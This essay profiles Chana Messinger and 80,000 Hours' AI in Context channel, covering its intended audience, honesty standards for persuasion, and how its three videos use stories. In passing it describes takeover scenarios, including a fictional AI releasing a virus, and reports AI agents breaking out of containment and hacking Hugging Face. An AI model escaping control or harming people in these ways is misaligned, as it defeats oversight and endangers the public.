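# Chana Messinger on explaining AI risk to broad audiences

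## Who Chana Messinger is and whom the videos are meant to reach

Chana Messinger is Head of Video at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that address large global problems. Messinger's team makes AI in Context, a YouTube channel whose long, documentary-style videos explain the risks of advanced AI to people who have not followed the subject. Since 2022 Messinger has also written forum posts, notes and comments about how to do this well: whom to address, how to persuade without misleading, how alarming to sound and what to ask of people afterwards.

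80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find out what helps others most and do it. EA has its own organisations, online forum and vocabulary. Two terms recur throughout the channel's work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control of its future.

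For more than a decade, 80,000 Hours ranked many world problems and advised people on all of them. In early 2025 it turned its active efforts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people (80,000 Hours, 2025). The video programme started the same year. Some people in EA disliked the change. In a forum comment, Messinger basically agreed that it was a loss for "cause neutral" EA, which doesn't commit to any one problem, but still thought it was right for the world. Messinger said the crux was whether AI risk is imminent and severe, meaning that someone who changed their mind about that would also change their mind about the shift.

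### From classes to videos

Much of Messinger's earlier public work was teaching. Messinger's personal website has notes from classes on "agency", a maths and ethics club for students, a talk to EA Oxford and a 2022 conference workshop on useful habits of mind. When a student in the club had heard that taking all the billionaires' money could end poverty, Messinger proposed looking it up, and remembers this as perhaps the club's best moment. Another note, "How To Have An Opinion", came from a conversation with someone who felt stressed at not having one, and works through whether Elon Musk buying Twitter was good or bad. In the Oxford talk, Messinger listed "the desire to round off the complicated edges to be more persuasive" among the ways people go wrong.

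Messinger then worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism on the community health team, which handles complaints and interpersonal problems within the movement. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from Messinger's list of forum posts, which includes the team's May 2023 public update under the name of a colleague, Eve McCormick. This indicates that Messinger was with the team in spring 2023, but it doesn't establish the job title or how long Messinger stayed.

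By April 2025 Messinger was advertising for someone to edit short videos for "the new 80,000 Hours Video Program", no editing experience required. The programme began very small. In *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?* (2025), a list of people and groups working in the area, Messinger counted two full-time staff, Messinger and the channel's host, Aric Floyd, plus contractors. Two more people joined around the turn of the year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*. The team of four that the organisation described in 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), a job advertisement from May, consists of:

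- Messinger, who leads it;
- Floyd, a former actor, who presents the videos and writes much of the scripts;
- Phoebe Brooks, a filmmaker, who leads on production and editing;
- Sage Bergerson, who runs operations.

### What Messinger wrote alone and what came from others

Readers who want Messinger's own views have to separate them from a good deal of joint work. Messinger's list of forum posts has twenty from January 2023 to April 2025. Five are under Messinger's name and fifteen are under a colleague's, including thirteen from one series on tools for reasoning together. In one of the five, from July 2023, Messinger asks readers for good "translated arguments", so the interest in carrying ideas from one audience to another predates the channel.

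The material about the videos is just as mixed in authorship. Messinger and Floyd wrote the launch post, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, together and introduced themselves at the start as Chana and Aric. Newsletters go out under the organisation's name. The fullest account of the first two videos, *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025), is Messinger's, with a note at the top that language models drafted parts of it and that Messinger checked almost everything. Some of the frankest statements are in the comments, which numbered 374 by February 2026. On the forum, Messinger warns that opinions there are personal by default but sometimes professional, and it is not always obvious which kind a given comment is.

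### The channel and its three long videos

AI in Context opened in July 2025, with Instagram and TikTok accounts alongside it. Messinger and Floyd wanted it to "inform, entertain, and energize", and to help people think about what part they might play in a period of fast change. Three long videos have come out:

- *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* (July 2025) retells AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which rapid AI progress ends either in human extinction or in an extreme concentration of power.
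- *If You Remember One AI Disaster, Make It This One* (October 2025) is about the episode in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted Nazi content and called itself MechaHitler.
- The third, from the first months of 2026, presents the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and adapts the fictional story at its centre.

Each had passed a million views by May 2026, when a fourth was in production. The fourth is not among the newest releases that 80,000 Hours listed on its site in November 2026. That list includes several video essays on AI risk by the organisation's podcast hosts, but they are not part of the AI in Context series, so they are poor evidence of how Messinger's team works.

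The channel joined a field that already had established names. Messinger's list of video makers includes Rob Miles and Rational Animations, who have explained AI safety on YouTube for years, as well as newer channels such as Siliconversations and a handful of documentary filmmakers. Messinger praised an older directory of AI safety videos but wanted to track a kind that was becoming more common, "with more urgency and higher production values". When a commenter suggested adding recordings of research talks, which serve people who already care enough to look for them, Messinger was glad the recordings existed but called them a different category.

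### The viewer the team had in mind

In the launch post, Messinger and Floyd said they hoped to reach thoughtful, smart people who had been lightly following the rise of AI and were not quite sure yet what they thought about it. They believed there were many such people. These viewers have no particular reason to trust a channel they have never heard of, which is part of why the team opened with a scenario rather than a lecture on existential risk.

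When the second video came out in October 2025, the team made the same point more bluntly, saying that lots of people know of AI without really knowing about it and aren't sure how to start thinking about it. These people sound much like the person in "How To Have An Opinion", who is stressed at having no view and needs a way to form one. Messinger does not draw the connection, but the videos seem to continue the teaching in another form.

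"Thoughtful people who have lightly followed AI" covers both a retired teacher and a software engineer, who would need different scripts. A commenter on the launch post pointed out that most of the public has had far less exposure to AI arguments than forum members, and asked whether the team had a method for deciding how much background to assume. A commenter on the announcement of the third video liked it but thought it might be too technical for a general audience, and asked whether the team had tested it on one.

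### Four messages

The launch post is more definite about what the viewer should come away with. The first video was to convey four things:

1. Superintelligence is plausible.
2. It might be coming soon.
3. It might determine a large part of how the coming years and decades play out.
4. It is not on track to go well.

The order matters, because each claim gives a reason to care about the next. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible has no use for a date, and someone who expects it in two centuries can leave the matter to other people. The third claim supplies the stakes but leaves open whether the effects are good or bad, so an AI enthusiast could accept all of the first three. The fourth, about where things are heading, is the only warning. It is also the only claim stated flatly; the others are hedged with "plausible" and "might".

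In none of the four videos does the team claim that AI will kill everyone. The scenario in the first video includes extinction as one ending, but the team later felt that it had not yet made the case for that outcome. In the newsletter that introduced the third video, 80,000 Hours described the first two as "circling the big idea without hitting it head-on". The big idea is the argument that the current path to superintelligence ends in everyone's death. The team does not agree with everything in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and says where it disagrees in the third video.

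Messinger's personal view is starker than the four messages. In a comment of 27 October 2026, replying to criticism of 80,000 Hours' focus on AI, Messinger described a real fear of dying, potentially very soon, along with everyone else, because people do not have control of AI. Messinger labelled the comment personal and let colleagues suggest edits before posting it. The four messages are therefore a selection from Messinger's views, chosen as a starting point for people who are undecided.

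### Habits of thought

The team wants to give viewers a way of reaching conclusions about AI as well as the conclusions themselves. In the launch post, Messinger and Floyd describe offering a "framework" that explains what is happening with AI better than most of the alternatives. They name three alternatives: describing it all as hype, looking only at certain ethical issues (which they think are not the whole story), and holding that people should develop AI as fast as possible. They leave the arguments against these views to the videos.

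According to the announcement of the MechaHitler video, the framework consists of observing trendlines, looking at the industry as a whole, and thinking about incentives.

Watching trendlines means judging AI by its direction over several years. Many people began thinking about AI when ChatGPT appeared. Messinger and Floyd treat that release as one point in a longer trend and want to catch viewers up on the rest. Comparing each year's systems with the previous year's shows how quickly errors are disappearing, which is more useful for guessing what comes next than catching one chatbot in an error.

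The other two habits are easiest to see in the MechaHitler video. On its own, the Grok episode is a grim and rather funny embarrassment for one company. The video goes on to discuss how xAI operates, its safety record, and Musk's shift from prominent advocate of caution to a more mixed position. It also uses the incident to introduce race dynamics, the pressure on each company to release a system before its rivals do. Asking about incentives here means asking what a company gains by moving fast and loses by waiting, regardless of what its founder once said about danger.

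These habits are reasonable but do not settle the question. A sceptic can study the same trendlines and expect them to flatten. Asking about incentives can also support either side. AI companies raise money by describing their products as world-changing, so a viewer who considers those incentives carefully might end up nearer to the "all hype" account than the team would like. Viewers need facts about what the systems can do before they can use the framework to choose between answers.

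Messinger has some sympathy for people who dislike being given a framework at all. A note on Messinger's personal website describes a mix of panic and aversion on meeting "totalizing worldviews", which replace a person's whole picture of the world and tell them they are wrong about what they think and feel. Messinger suggests three ways to cope. One is to immerse yourself in the worldview for a day or a month and decide afterwards. Another is to play with it, switching between it and everything else you think, and keep whatever is useful. The third is to ask what the world would look like if it were true, then check. The third may suit a viewer who has just met the idea of superintelligence.

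### Whom the team was actually trying to reach

In its first months, the team concentrated on finding out whether it could make good videos at all, which Messinger called "product validation". In a comment on an outside analysis of how cost-effective AI safety videos are, Messinger wrote that the team was "not currently focused really heavily on getting to the right target audience" and would think more about audience later. The comment is undated, but Messinger wrote it about a month before the next release was due, which puts it around September 2025.

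This is compatible with the launch post, since a team can picture a viewer while writing a script and still make no effort to reach such viewers. The description of the undecided, thoughtful viewer therefore shows whom the team had in mind, but it is little evidence of who watched.

"Target audience" also seems to mean two things. The launch post is aimed at anyone curious and undecided. The other sense is much narrower and covers the people 80,000 Hours exists to move into particular careers. In *Expression of interest*, a call for video contractors, the organisation hoped video would become a huge part of how it explains why and how its audience can help with the transition to advanced AI. Messinger appears to use the narrower sense in the December 2025 retrospective, which compares video viewers with readers of the 80,000 Hours website. The viewers are "much less selected" for being in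 the target audience, and probably less engaged, because watching is more passive than reading, but most of them would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. Messinger added that the team had no good data on who was watching.

The 80,000 Hours newsletter, which goes to 500,000 people, sent many of the first viewers to the AI 2027 video. The click-through rate (the share of people shown a video who click on it) rose as YouTube began showing it to strangers, and Messinger took this as a sign that they liked it even more than the newsletter readers did. That inference is weak because the team was changing titles and thumbnails throughout the same period, and better thumbnails would raise the rate even if the audience stayed the same. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes making dozens of thumbnail variants for each video, most of them after launch, and running the ones that win.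 Still, the rise suggests that the video's appeal did not depend on people who already knew 80,000 Hours.

By May 2026 the team's plans had shifted towards reaching more people of every kind. The job advertisement is for someone to bring the videos to international audiences, for example on the Chinese platforms Bilibili and WeChat, and to build a community space for viewers. Later that year 80,000 Hours wrote of "fast-changing public sentiment" about existential risk, after hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked the company Hugging Face. People who followed AI lightly had mostly heard about chatbots in July 2025, but by the end of 2026 they would also have heard about a break-in that AI agents organised themselves.

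## Being honest with people you want to persuade

An undecided viewer who has never heard of AI in Context can't easily tell whether its makers are being honest. Most of Messinger's writing about honesty predates the channel. It dates from 2022 and 2023, when Messinger worked on the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team and was for a time its interim head. It mostly covers recruiting for EA, how organisations behave, and conversations between two people. Applying it to mass video is an inference, but it seems reasonable because a video-maker also wants to persuade strangers of something important without tricking them.

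### The onion test

*The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty*, which Messinger wrote with the AI researcher Andrew Critch in September 2022, proposes a way of keeping things private without deceiving anyone. The idea was Critch's. People and organisations have layers, and others see further in as they get closer. You pass the test if each layer hides what is inside without misleading people about it. Someone who gets to know you better, or rises in your organisation, will learn new things, but the kind of thing they learn shouldn't shock them.

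In one failing example, a person asks to take notes on a conversation and then mocks each point in a group chat of twelve people, some of whom know the speaker. In the passing version, the person also asks to share unfiltered thoughts with colleagues, and later writes to them that the speaker seems overconfident. The person shares an unflattering opinion both times, but in the second case the speaker had fair warning. How much warning people need depends on what they already expect, so nobody would have to mention their mocking group chat if everyone kept one.

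Critch treats the test as a complete approach to honesty and reports not having lied since 2008. Messinger uses it as a quick check, asking what on the inside would shock people. Messinger found it useful for discussing an organisation's strategy, where you can't tell everyone everything but shouldn't mislead them. Messinger expected it to fail sometimes, because an unskilled attempt at integrity can reveal that you have a secret.

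In another of the examples that fail the test, someone says they keep their health information private and turns out to run a cocaine dealership. A commenter on the version that Messinger and Critch posted to the EA Forum pointed out that drug dealing has nothing to do with health, and that people expect criminals to keep quiet anyway. The commenter suggested replacing the dealer with a person who has a sexually transmitted disease and doesn't tell partners. The objection matters because the test depends on which "types" of information you have hidden, and the post doesn't define a type.

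Another commenter gave the example of a gay person in a country that criminalises gay sex. The neighbours would be shocked to find out, but the person's silence is hardly a failure of integrity. Outright lying, meanwhile, would pass the test if people were cynical enough to expect it. The commenter thought the standard reduced to "they should have known what they were getting into". One reply conceded that the test is about honesty and not integrity as a whole. That narrows the claim, but honesty would still depend on what other people expect. Another reply suggested telling people more when you will be dealing with them for a long time, especially if their expectations seem to differ from yours. Friends and colleagues can do that, but a video-maker can't adjust the script for each viewer.

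A third commenter asked whether the duty is only to avoid pushing people towards false beliefs, or also to correct false beliefs they already hold. Messinger replied that the two duties are pretty similar if you have a good idea of what people already believe and don't draw a sharp line between acting and failing to act. On Messinger's account, if many viewers assume that AI companies understand how their systems work inside, and a video-maker who knows this says nothing, those viewers are about as misled as if the video had told them so. Messinger thought that knowing people's prior beliefs was potentially the hardest part. It was harder still for a channel that had no good data on its viewers.

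Saying that you have a secret may not be enough either. A later reviewer imagined someone who says only that they keep their finances private. Some listeners will assume the person is poor and others will assume they are rich, and a friend who keeps paying for dinner may be annoyed to learn the truth. The reviewer liked the post but didn't think the test was settled or widely known enough for people to understand what you meant by saying you followed it.

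### When organised outreach goes wrong

A few weeks earlier, in two notes of 13 September 2022 in *ChanaMessinger's Quick takes*, Messinger (2022) had tried to answer the related questions of why organised persuasion makes people uncomfortable and whether they are right to be.

The main example is a friendly Christian on a college campus who asks about your interests and connects all of them to Jesus. Later you find your name in a spreadsheet as a "potential convert", and the questions you were so pleased to answer in a blog post for evangelists. Messinger would feel extremely weird about that, though less so than most people, having some respect for the hustle. But each step towards the spreadsheet looks reasonable:

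1. You are a Christian and want to save other people from hell.
2. You want to talk to people about it, build a community, and persuade them with arguments you think are good.
3. Other people want the same thing, so you compare approaches.
4. Some of their questions and framings seem better than yours, so you switch.
5. You are talking to so many people that you start writing down what each one said and wanted.
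6. You share the notes, so that nobody has to sit through the same conversation again.
7. You tell the other evangelists who isn't interested, so that they leave those people alone.
8. You recommend books and conferences to the people who are excited, and make it easy for them to go.

Messinger admitted that this was probably too charitable. Evangelists do actively want to convert people, and they may lose interest in anyone who doesn't respond. Still, nothing in the list requires deceiving anybody. For contrast, Messinger described a process that does seem bad:

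- You try to maximise the number of EAs (people in the movement).
- You use arguments that you don't think hold up, because they work at getting people to join.
- You make people feel weird and bad for disagreeing, whether you mean to or not.
- You encourage them to repress their disagreements.
- You get work out of them that they won't endorse having given in a few years, or wouldn't if they knew what you know.

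Messinger gave using arguments you know to be bad as an extreme case, and didn't think EAs did this. The treatment of dissent and the exploitation of people's work seemed the worst parts. Messinger especially wanted to avoid exploiting people's work, and elsewhere warned newcomers not to let their feet go faster than their brain, or they might look around in two years and feel tricked. The good and bad processes can feel much the same to the people carrying them out. They can also look the same from outside, so a spreadsheet alone doesn't show which one you have found.

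### Arguing from someone else's reasons

Arguing from another person's crux is a harder case, close to using bad arguments. Suppose your own crux is that AI might kill everyone, and you are talking to an official whose main concern is terrorism. You could truthfully say that AI may help terrorists make biological weapons, even though that isn't your reason for the meeting. Messinger asked whether arguing this way is dishonest and left the question open. In a later reply, Messinger said it might look similar to using unsound arguments, but wasn't sure even of that.

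Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote AI 2027, thought it was often fine but worried about "Goodharting", which means pursuing a measure so hard that it no longer reflects what you wanted. A group that looks for the message that converts the most people as fast as possible may well find it and end up with a less healthy community. For the same reason, Lifland questioned the aim of maximising the number of EAs, which Messinger had called a reasonable implication of what they believe. Messinger later told another reader that the aim should be thoughtful people who know which ideas they accept and what they are unsure about.

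Another commenter proposed systematising only the decisions about where to spend effort, such as which people to follow up with, and keeping the conversations natural. Messinger wasn't convinced that this solved the problem. If you talk about animal welfare with someone because you know they care about it, it is hard to say whether the conversation is natural or systematised.

Lifland's answer is mostly about the effects on the movement. The official might still feel used, even if nobody had optimised the message. *Deep Honesty*, a later essay, calls part of this problem "shallow honesty", which means not saying things you know to be false. People who practise it still often choose which true things to say in order to bring about some outcome. In October 2022, Messinger admitted to a similar habit of treating questions as moves in a game and giving whichever answer helped the conversation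 end up in the right place.

The onion test gives a partial answer. One advocate who worries about existential risk said they were tempted to mention it only briefly and then talk about terrorists and cyberattacks. The advocate's rule was that you needn't emphasise your strangest beliefs, but the listener shouldn't be surprised to learn everything you think. With the official, that would mean talking about biological weapons and also saying that you have bigger and less conventional worries. The official can then ask about them or discount what you say.

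### The red face test

Messinger's standard for outreach is the red face test, which is to act in such a way that people would mostly not be bothered if they knew why you were treating them as you do. Messinger tried two other standards first. "Treating people as ends" didn't help without knowing where the obligation stops. Acting in the interests of the person you are talking to didn't describe what Messinger was doing, since joining EA may well make someone's life less pleasant.

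The red face test is about your motives, whereas the onion test is about what you conceal. You could truthfully tell someone you would love to have coffee and still fail the red face test, because you only asked after scoring them as a promising recruit. You can pass the test and still keep a good deal private. Messinger thought it was often inappropriate to be too explicit, for example about exactly how you are assessing someone, but that people should perhaps be told more often that they are being assessed.

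In one of the original examples, Messinger called digital sentience, the possibility that computer programs could have feelings, a weird reason to do a lot of things. Lifland took this as a suggestion to keep quiet about it, and objected that it was central to how many people in the movement see the world. Lifland also doubted that it would put off many of the most promising people in the long run, even if their first reaction was "huh??". Messinger answered that these had been two separate thoughts, and that digital sentience should definitely come up, though it may not be the first thing to mention because it isn't most people's crux.

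### What an honest introduction sounds like

Suppose a student group gives newcomers a scripted introductory talk, then a series of dinners that move from the least unusual ideas to the strangest. Messinger had heard of groups doing such things, with varying confidence in the reports, and wrote as someone who didn't do this kind of organising. The order is defensible because the later ideas need more background. But a student who only discovers the plan at the fifth dinner may reasonably wonder what else the organisers have planned.

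Messinger's remedy is for the organiser to say at the start that this is a standard talk, which helps the group avoid missing important ideas or caveats. The organiser then explains that the early dinners "start with the less weird ones" because the core ideas are valuable whether or not people accept the rest, and that the group will explore a wider range later. A student who hears this knows that stranger ideas are coming and can ask about them. But the announcement doesn't say what those ideas are, so a student who would have walked out on hearing them has to ask or wait to find out.

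Messinger drafted similar lines for record-keeping, in which the organiser asks permission to take notes that other organisers can see. The lines are suitable only if they are true, and Messinger thought better versions were possible. They also require some social skill and a belief that the work is worthwhile and needs no apology. Messinger called transparency a "quick trick" that would markedly improve things without fixing everything. One commenter disliked the phrase, saying that openness works precisely when it isn't a trick.

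### Other complaints about how EA talks

Messinger's most concrete criticism is of undisclosed scripts and spreadsheets. Another is that advice changes faster than people can act on it. For years EA encouraged some people to "earn to give", meaning to take a well-paid job and donate much of the income. Then the movement got a lot more money, and people began saying that it needed talent more than funding. In November 2023 Messinger wrote that some of these people had ended up "pretty jerked around", having chosen careers that would take years to produce results and then lost status halfway through. Priorities do change, but Messinger doubted that any wording could convey that something is the best thing in the world to do now and may be basically useless next year. Messinger also raised the possibility of some form of insurance for people who take the advice. A viewer who changes career because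 of a video about AI runs a similar risk.

In March 2023 Messinger complained that people treat the "EA" label as a stamp of approval. Organisations that use it vary a lot in competence, effectiveness and values. People who spend time around professional EAs know this so well that they don't think to say it, so newcomers don't find out. Messinger advised asking around, and assuming that almost anything in the movement strikes some smart people in it as totally wrongheaded.

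While explaining a job search to friends and family, Messinger needed a way to say why helping one person didn't feel like enough, without sounding like a jerk. "That's not effective" insults whoever is doing the helping, so Messinger began talking about "ambitious altruism", because "I want to be more ambitious than that" describes only the speaker. The phrase keeps most of the meaning of "effective", since if you could do more with the same resources, you have room to be more ambitious.

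Messinger also worried about being "too convincing". After a conference in Oxford in March 2022, Messinger concluded that much of EA's appeal is that it gives people who are searching for a worldview one that makes sense, and that such people might get very deeply into it.

### Earnestness, and whom to trust about what

Messinger advises being earnest, which means saying what you think and why, even if the reason is that you read the title of a YouTube video, and admitting when you are confused or don't know what to do. Messinger found this "shockingly effective", but added "at least in this social space". The evidence is one person's experience, mostly among people who admire frankness and already share many assumptions. Strangers may take "I'm not sure" as a reason to stop listening, and Messinger offers no evidence on whether they do.

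In comments as interim head of community health, Messinger said that answering questions one to one was often much easier than answering them publicly, because addressing many audiences at once takes a lot more thought and care. Forum readers alone included established members, newcomers and journalists. Messinger wanted people to understand how the team worked so that they could decide how much weight to give its statements.

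Trust should also depend on the subject. In June 2023 Messinger called it "a two-argument function", meaning that you trust someone in a particular domain rather than in general. Otherwise one impressive quality makes you believe everything a person says, or one bad quality makes you dismiss it all. A commenter noted that a standard academic model already treats ability as specific to a domain. Messinger wanted to include more than technical skill, such as thinking especially clearly about a subject or having fewer biases about it. By that standard, a viewer could trust AI in Context's account of what a company did and still doubt the channel's forecasts.

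### Trying the tests on the videos

The first video does fairly well on the onion test. A viewer who later read about Messinger's fear of dying because of AI should not be shocked, since one of the video's endings is extinction. The viewer might be more surprised that the 80,000 Hours website lists jobs at AI companies, which some forum members dispute.

The red face test is harder to apply, because nobody is keeping notes on individual viewers. The nearest equivalent is the team's practice of trying dozens of thumbnails and keeping the winners, which is also the kind of optimisation for numbers that worried Lifland. Most viewers probably wouldn't mind, since they know YouTube channels compete for clicks, but they would have more reason to if the winning thumbnail promised something that wasn't in the video.

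## Using a story to carry the argument

AI in Context opened with a story because viewers didn't yet know its makers. In the launch post, Messinger and Aric Floyd said a wide audience would have reason to watch a compelling story even without trusting the people behind it. They thought a video on why AI might pose an existential risk could depend more on trust, which the channel hadn't yet earned.

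A commenter on the EA Forum had the opposite intuition. A story about future AI makes specific predictions, and the commenter thought these require more trust than an abstract model that states its assumptions and the alternative explanations. The team doesn't appear to have replied.

The disagreement about trust arises partly because Messinger and Floyd were mainly explaining why someone would start watching, while the commenter was asking why anyone would believe what they heard. People open a thriller without checking the novelist's credentials, but viewers need some reason to take the story seriously if they are supposed to come away thinking that superintelligence may arrive soon.

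The commenter has a good point about belief. Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has only about a 35% chance of happening, even though no single step looks doubtful.

The first video deals with this by relying on trust in a forecaster with a track record rather than in an unknown channel. In the transcript published as Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, the narration soon turns to Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the scenario. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted the rise of chatbots, $100 million training runs and controls on exporting AI chips.

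There is some evidence on whether stories hold people's attention. According to Messinger, viewers watched on average 29% of the AI 2027 video and 35% of the MechaHitler video. 80,000 Hours had earlier made two videos from its "problem profiles", which explain why a problem matters. Viewers watched on average 23% of the one on AI and 35% of the one on biosecurity. This is a rough comparison because the videos may have differed in length and audience, but the biosecurity video held its viewers about as well as the MechaHitler video did. The stories also drew far more people than the team expected, which fits the claim that stories get strangers to start watching better than it fits any claim that stories keep them watching.

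The evidence on whether viewers were convinced is anecdotal and mixed. One forum user, Clara Torres Latorre, showed the first video to some acquaintances, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype or doom. *Superintelligence?*, a viewer's critique, calls the video important but "wildly speculative". A commenter on the launch post who had already read AI 2027 said the video was more emotional, but didn't say whether it was more convincing.

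### AI 2027: a finished scenario

The video team chose its first topic quickly because the story already existed. The AI Futures Project, with help from the blogger Scott Alexander, had combined forecasts and fiction in a month-by-month account of the next few years. The video team turned this account into a video in about nine weeks. They had expected to make something like an explainer from the news site Vox. The cinematic look, which Messinger calls "kind of a lucky accident", came from Brooks's background in film and Floyd's in acting.

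Matt Reardon wrote a critique of the video. In Messinger's summary, his main objection was that the video doesn't make an argument. In a scenario, one event follows another, often with no explanation of why the author expects it to.

The video leaves out reasoning that Kokotajlo gave on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Host Luisa Rodriguez played the video's soundtrack, which she called "kind of a rough summary" of the forecast, and then asked him about the details. In the scenario, superintelligent AI transforms the physical economy in about a year. Kokotajlo said his group started from how fast the American economy changed during the Second World War and guessed that superintelligence might change it five times faster. They reasoned that the best industrialists are much faster than ordinary good managers, so people are probably not close to any natural limit on speed.

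Rodriguez objected that lobbying, regulation and people's slowness to adopt new tools delay even very profitable technology. Kokotajlo agreed that they would slow things down enormously, and said this was why it takes a whole year. If you heard only that it took a year, without the wartime comparison or the factor of five, you could believe it or not, but you would have no reasoning to dispute.

Another forum user complained that the video lacked important caveats:

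- The scenario depends on its authors' intuitions, so viewers who don't share or trust them have little reason to accept its conclusions.
- Some critics say that modelling choices largely determined the dates, whatever data went in.
- The forecast extrapolates from a graph by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and the graph has serious limitations.

The user also thought the video suggested more agreement among experts than there was. *Our videos*, a page on the 80,000 Hours website, presents it as a scenario that "experts think could unfold", which is true of some experts, but readers could easily take it to mean most of them.

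The forecasters were less certain than a single storyline suggests. Their updated models gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for AI that can outdo the best human programmers, with a roughly 25–40% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027. A narrator can explain that spread, but the story still has to set its events in a particular year.

In the video's defence, a plausible path is worth something even without proof that events will follow it. In *Notes on AI 2027*, a reader who recommends the video says that a believable route built from existing mechanisms stayed with them more than the date or the accuracy of the prediction. Someone who can't imagine how chatbots could lead to catastrophe has one less objection after seeing such a route. The story therefore supports the first of the team's four messages, that superintelligence is plausible, much better than the message that things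 are not on track to go well. Reardon's criticism is strongest against the latter.

### MechaHitler: a news story

For the second video, the team looked for "a juicy news story" with some depth and chose Grok's meltdown. It gave them an excuse to talk about xAI's safety record, race dynamics, loss of control, concentration of power and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The cause also made a good detail, because xAI had accidentally given Grok a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot follows) that was wrong but surprisingly similar to the intended one.

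A news story largely avoids the problem with predictions because viewers can look up what happened. Reardon thought this video did better. The video still has to connect a chatbot posting abuse to the loss of control over much more capable systems, and that connection needs an argument whether or not the story is true.

The team took three ideas from the first video that it wanted to test: that production value matters, that story matters, and that 35 to 40 minutes is a good length. It also hoped to find out whether:

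- it could write its own stories, without relying on ones that experts and Scott Alexander had already written;
- its level of depth was right;
- it had the right mix of seriousness and humour;
- it was all right to trim parts of the MechaHitler story, or whether some of the value comes from being able to say you told the whole thing.

The second video was a weak test of most of these explanations because it was also a long, expensive-looking story. Its success can't show that either the story or the production value was the reason. The team would have learned more from a cheap story or a lavish lecture. The video did show that the team could draw an audience with its own material. It had no famous scenario to rely on, and although it drew fewer viewers than the first, it still drew far more than the team had originally expected from a new channel.

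### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: a story with its argument

After approaching their central message indirectly twice, Messinger and Floyd (2026) wrote in *New Video* that they wanted to go through a whole argument for worrying about existential risk from losing control of AI at least once. This was close to the kind of video they had avoided at launch. By then the channel had gained about 250,000 subscribers from its first two videos, so it could count on more trust, though Messinger and Floyd don't give that as a reason.

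Yudkowsky and Soares researched the problem for decades, then turned to public communication because they concluded that research would not achieve enough in time. Their book was convenient for the video because it contains both a fictional scenario and an argument. The video adds current AI research to the scenario, and the team describes the book's argument as one of several for expecting a catastrophe.

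Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours because the team wanted to understand his entire worldview, rather than just have him summarise the book. The video also has interviews with people with a range of views on the book, including US congressman Bill Foster, former senior Trump AI adviser Dean Ball, and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The makers then say where they themselves agree and disagree with Soares and Yudkowsky.

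This answers much of what critics said about the first video. The viewer hears reasons as well as events, and learns that informed people dispute those reasons. It also gives the viewer more to follow. Jacob Peacock, who had worked on research into factory-farming documentaries, found the story compelling but worried in a comment that the video was too technical for a general audience.

Simon Newstead couldn't tell how Sable, the AI in the story, stopped its competitors, or why the virus it released stopped at 10%. He also thought the section on extinction didn't make clear why Sable acted as it did. Even if the point was that people won't know, he said, the video should have made that explicit.

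Newstead's last complaint stems partly from the subject itself. A plot is easiest to follow when you understand what the characters want, but people may be unable to understand the plans of an AI much cleverer than they are. The storyteller can invent a motive that makes sense, which weakens the argument, or leave the motive obscure and lose some of the audience. The best solution seems to be the one Newstead suggested, which is to say outright that the obscurity is deliberate. He liked the interviews and news clips, so interruptions to the story didn't bother him. Newstead and Peacock were commenting on a forum where AI risk is a familiar subject, and people new to the subject may have been more confused, or less worried about the details.

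### How much depth, and who checks it

The team's rough standard for depth was that a video shouldn't go into too much detail for YouTube, but should contain enough serious argument that people the team trusts would be excited for others to see it. The team says the MechaHitler video left out "a million points and counterarguments."

The first video seems to have met the second half of the standard. Messinger reports good feedback from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Two people in the online chat of Constellation, an AI safety research centre, said the video was the one thing they would recommend to a friend. All three already take the risk seriously, so you can't tell from their approval whether a sceptic would find the argument fair.

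Several groups check the scripts, including colleagues at 80,000 Hours, outside volunteers and technical advisers. A typical round of editing can bring more than 200 comments, some about pacing and some about whether to reshoot a section. If a technical point still isn't clear, the team records new narration or reshoots the section. Technical advisers sign off before launch. For the third video, the advisers were Steven Adler and Alex Lawsen.

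Reviewers can catch a false statement more easily than a missing counterargument, because each line of a script can be accurate while the whole gives a lopsided picture. Interviewing people who disagree, as in the third video, helps with this in a way fact-checking can't.

Messinger also thinks it is very important that the host understands the subject. Messinger believes Floyd has "genuinely formed his own takes", and that this comes through on screen as nuance and earnestness. A presenter who was only reading someone else's script could hardly question Soares for five hours or explain where they disagreed with him.

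Messinger calls scripting the team's biggest bottleneck, because a script needs research, a strong opening, a structure, a storyline and technical points that fit the storyline. The team keeps a document of dozens of possible topics and looks for "stories we can attach important technical points to, rather than pure explainers". It rewrote the scripts for its first two videos up to the last minute, which led to some of the reshoots.

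### Why not make several short videos?

Abramovitch and Austin (2025) wrote *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* to bring cost-effectiveness calculations to AI safety, where they rarely saw any. Such comparisons require putting a value on a minute of viewing, and one 45-minute video may not be worth the same as nine five-minute ones.

Messinger gave three reasons not to make shorter videos. A five-minute video probably wouldn't do well on YouTube, whereas 45-minute videos have a niche. Editing time grows with length, but Messinger wasn't convinced that total effort does, because much of the work is finding a story and telling it well. A video also needs to be long enough to tell its story, because part of its value is leaving people with a memorable overall sense of what it was about, which they may not get from a fragment. Messinger said 20-minute videos might be a good choice when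 the story is short enough, and had no view on how much value each further minute adds.

Another AI safety video-maker preferred long videos because short-form creators have very little influence over what their audience does. Many people in the field say they first came to it through Rob Miles's videos.

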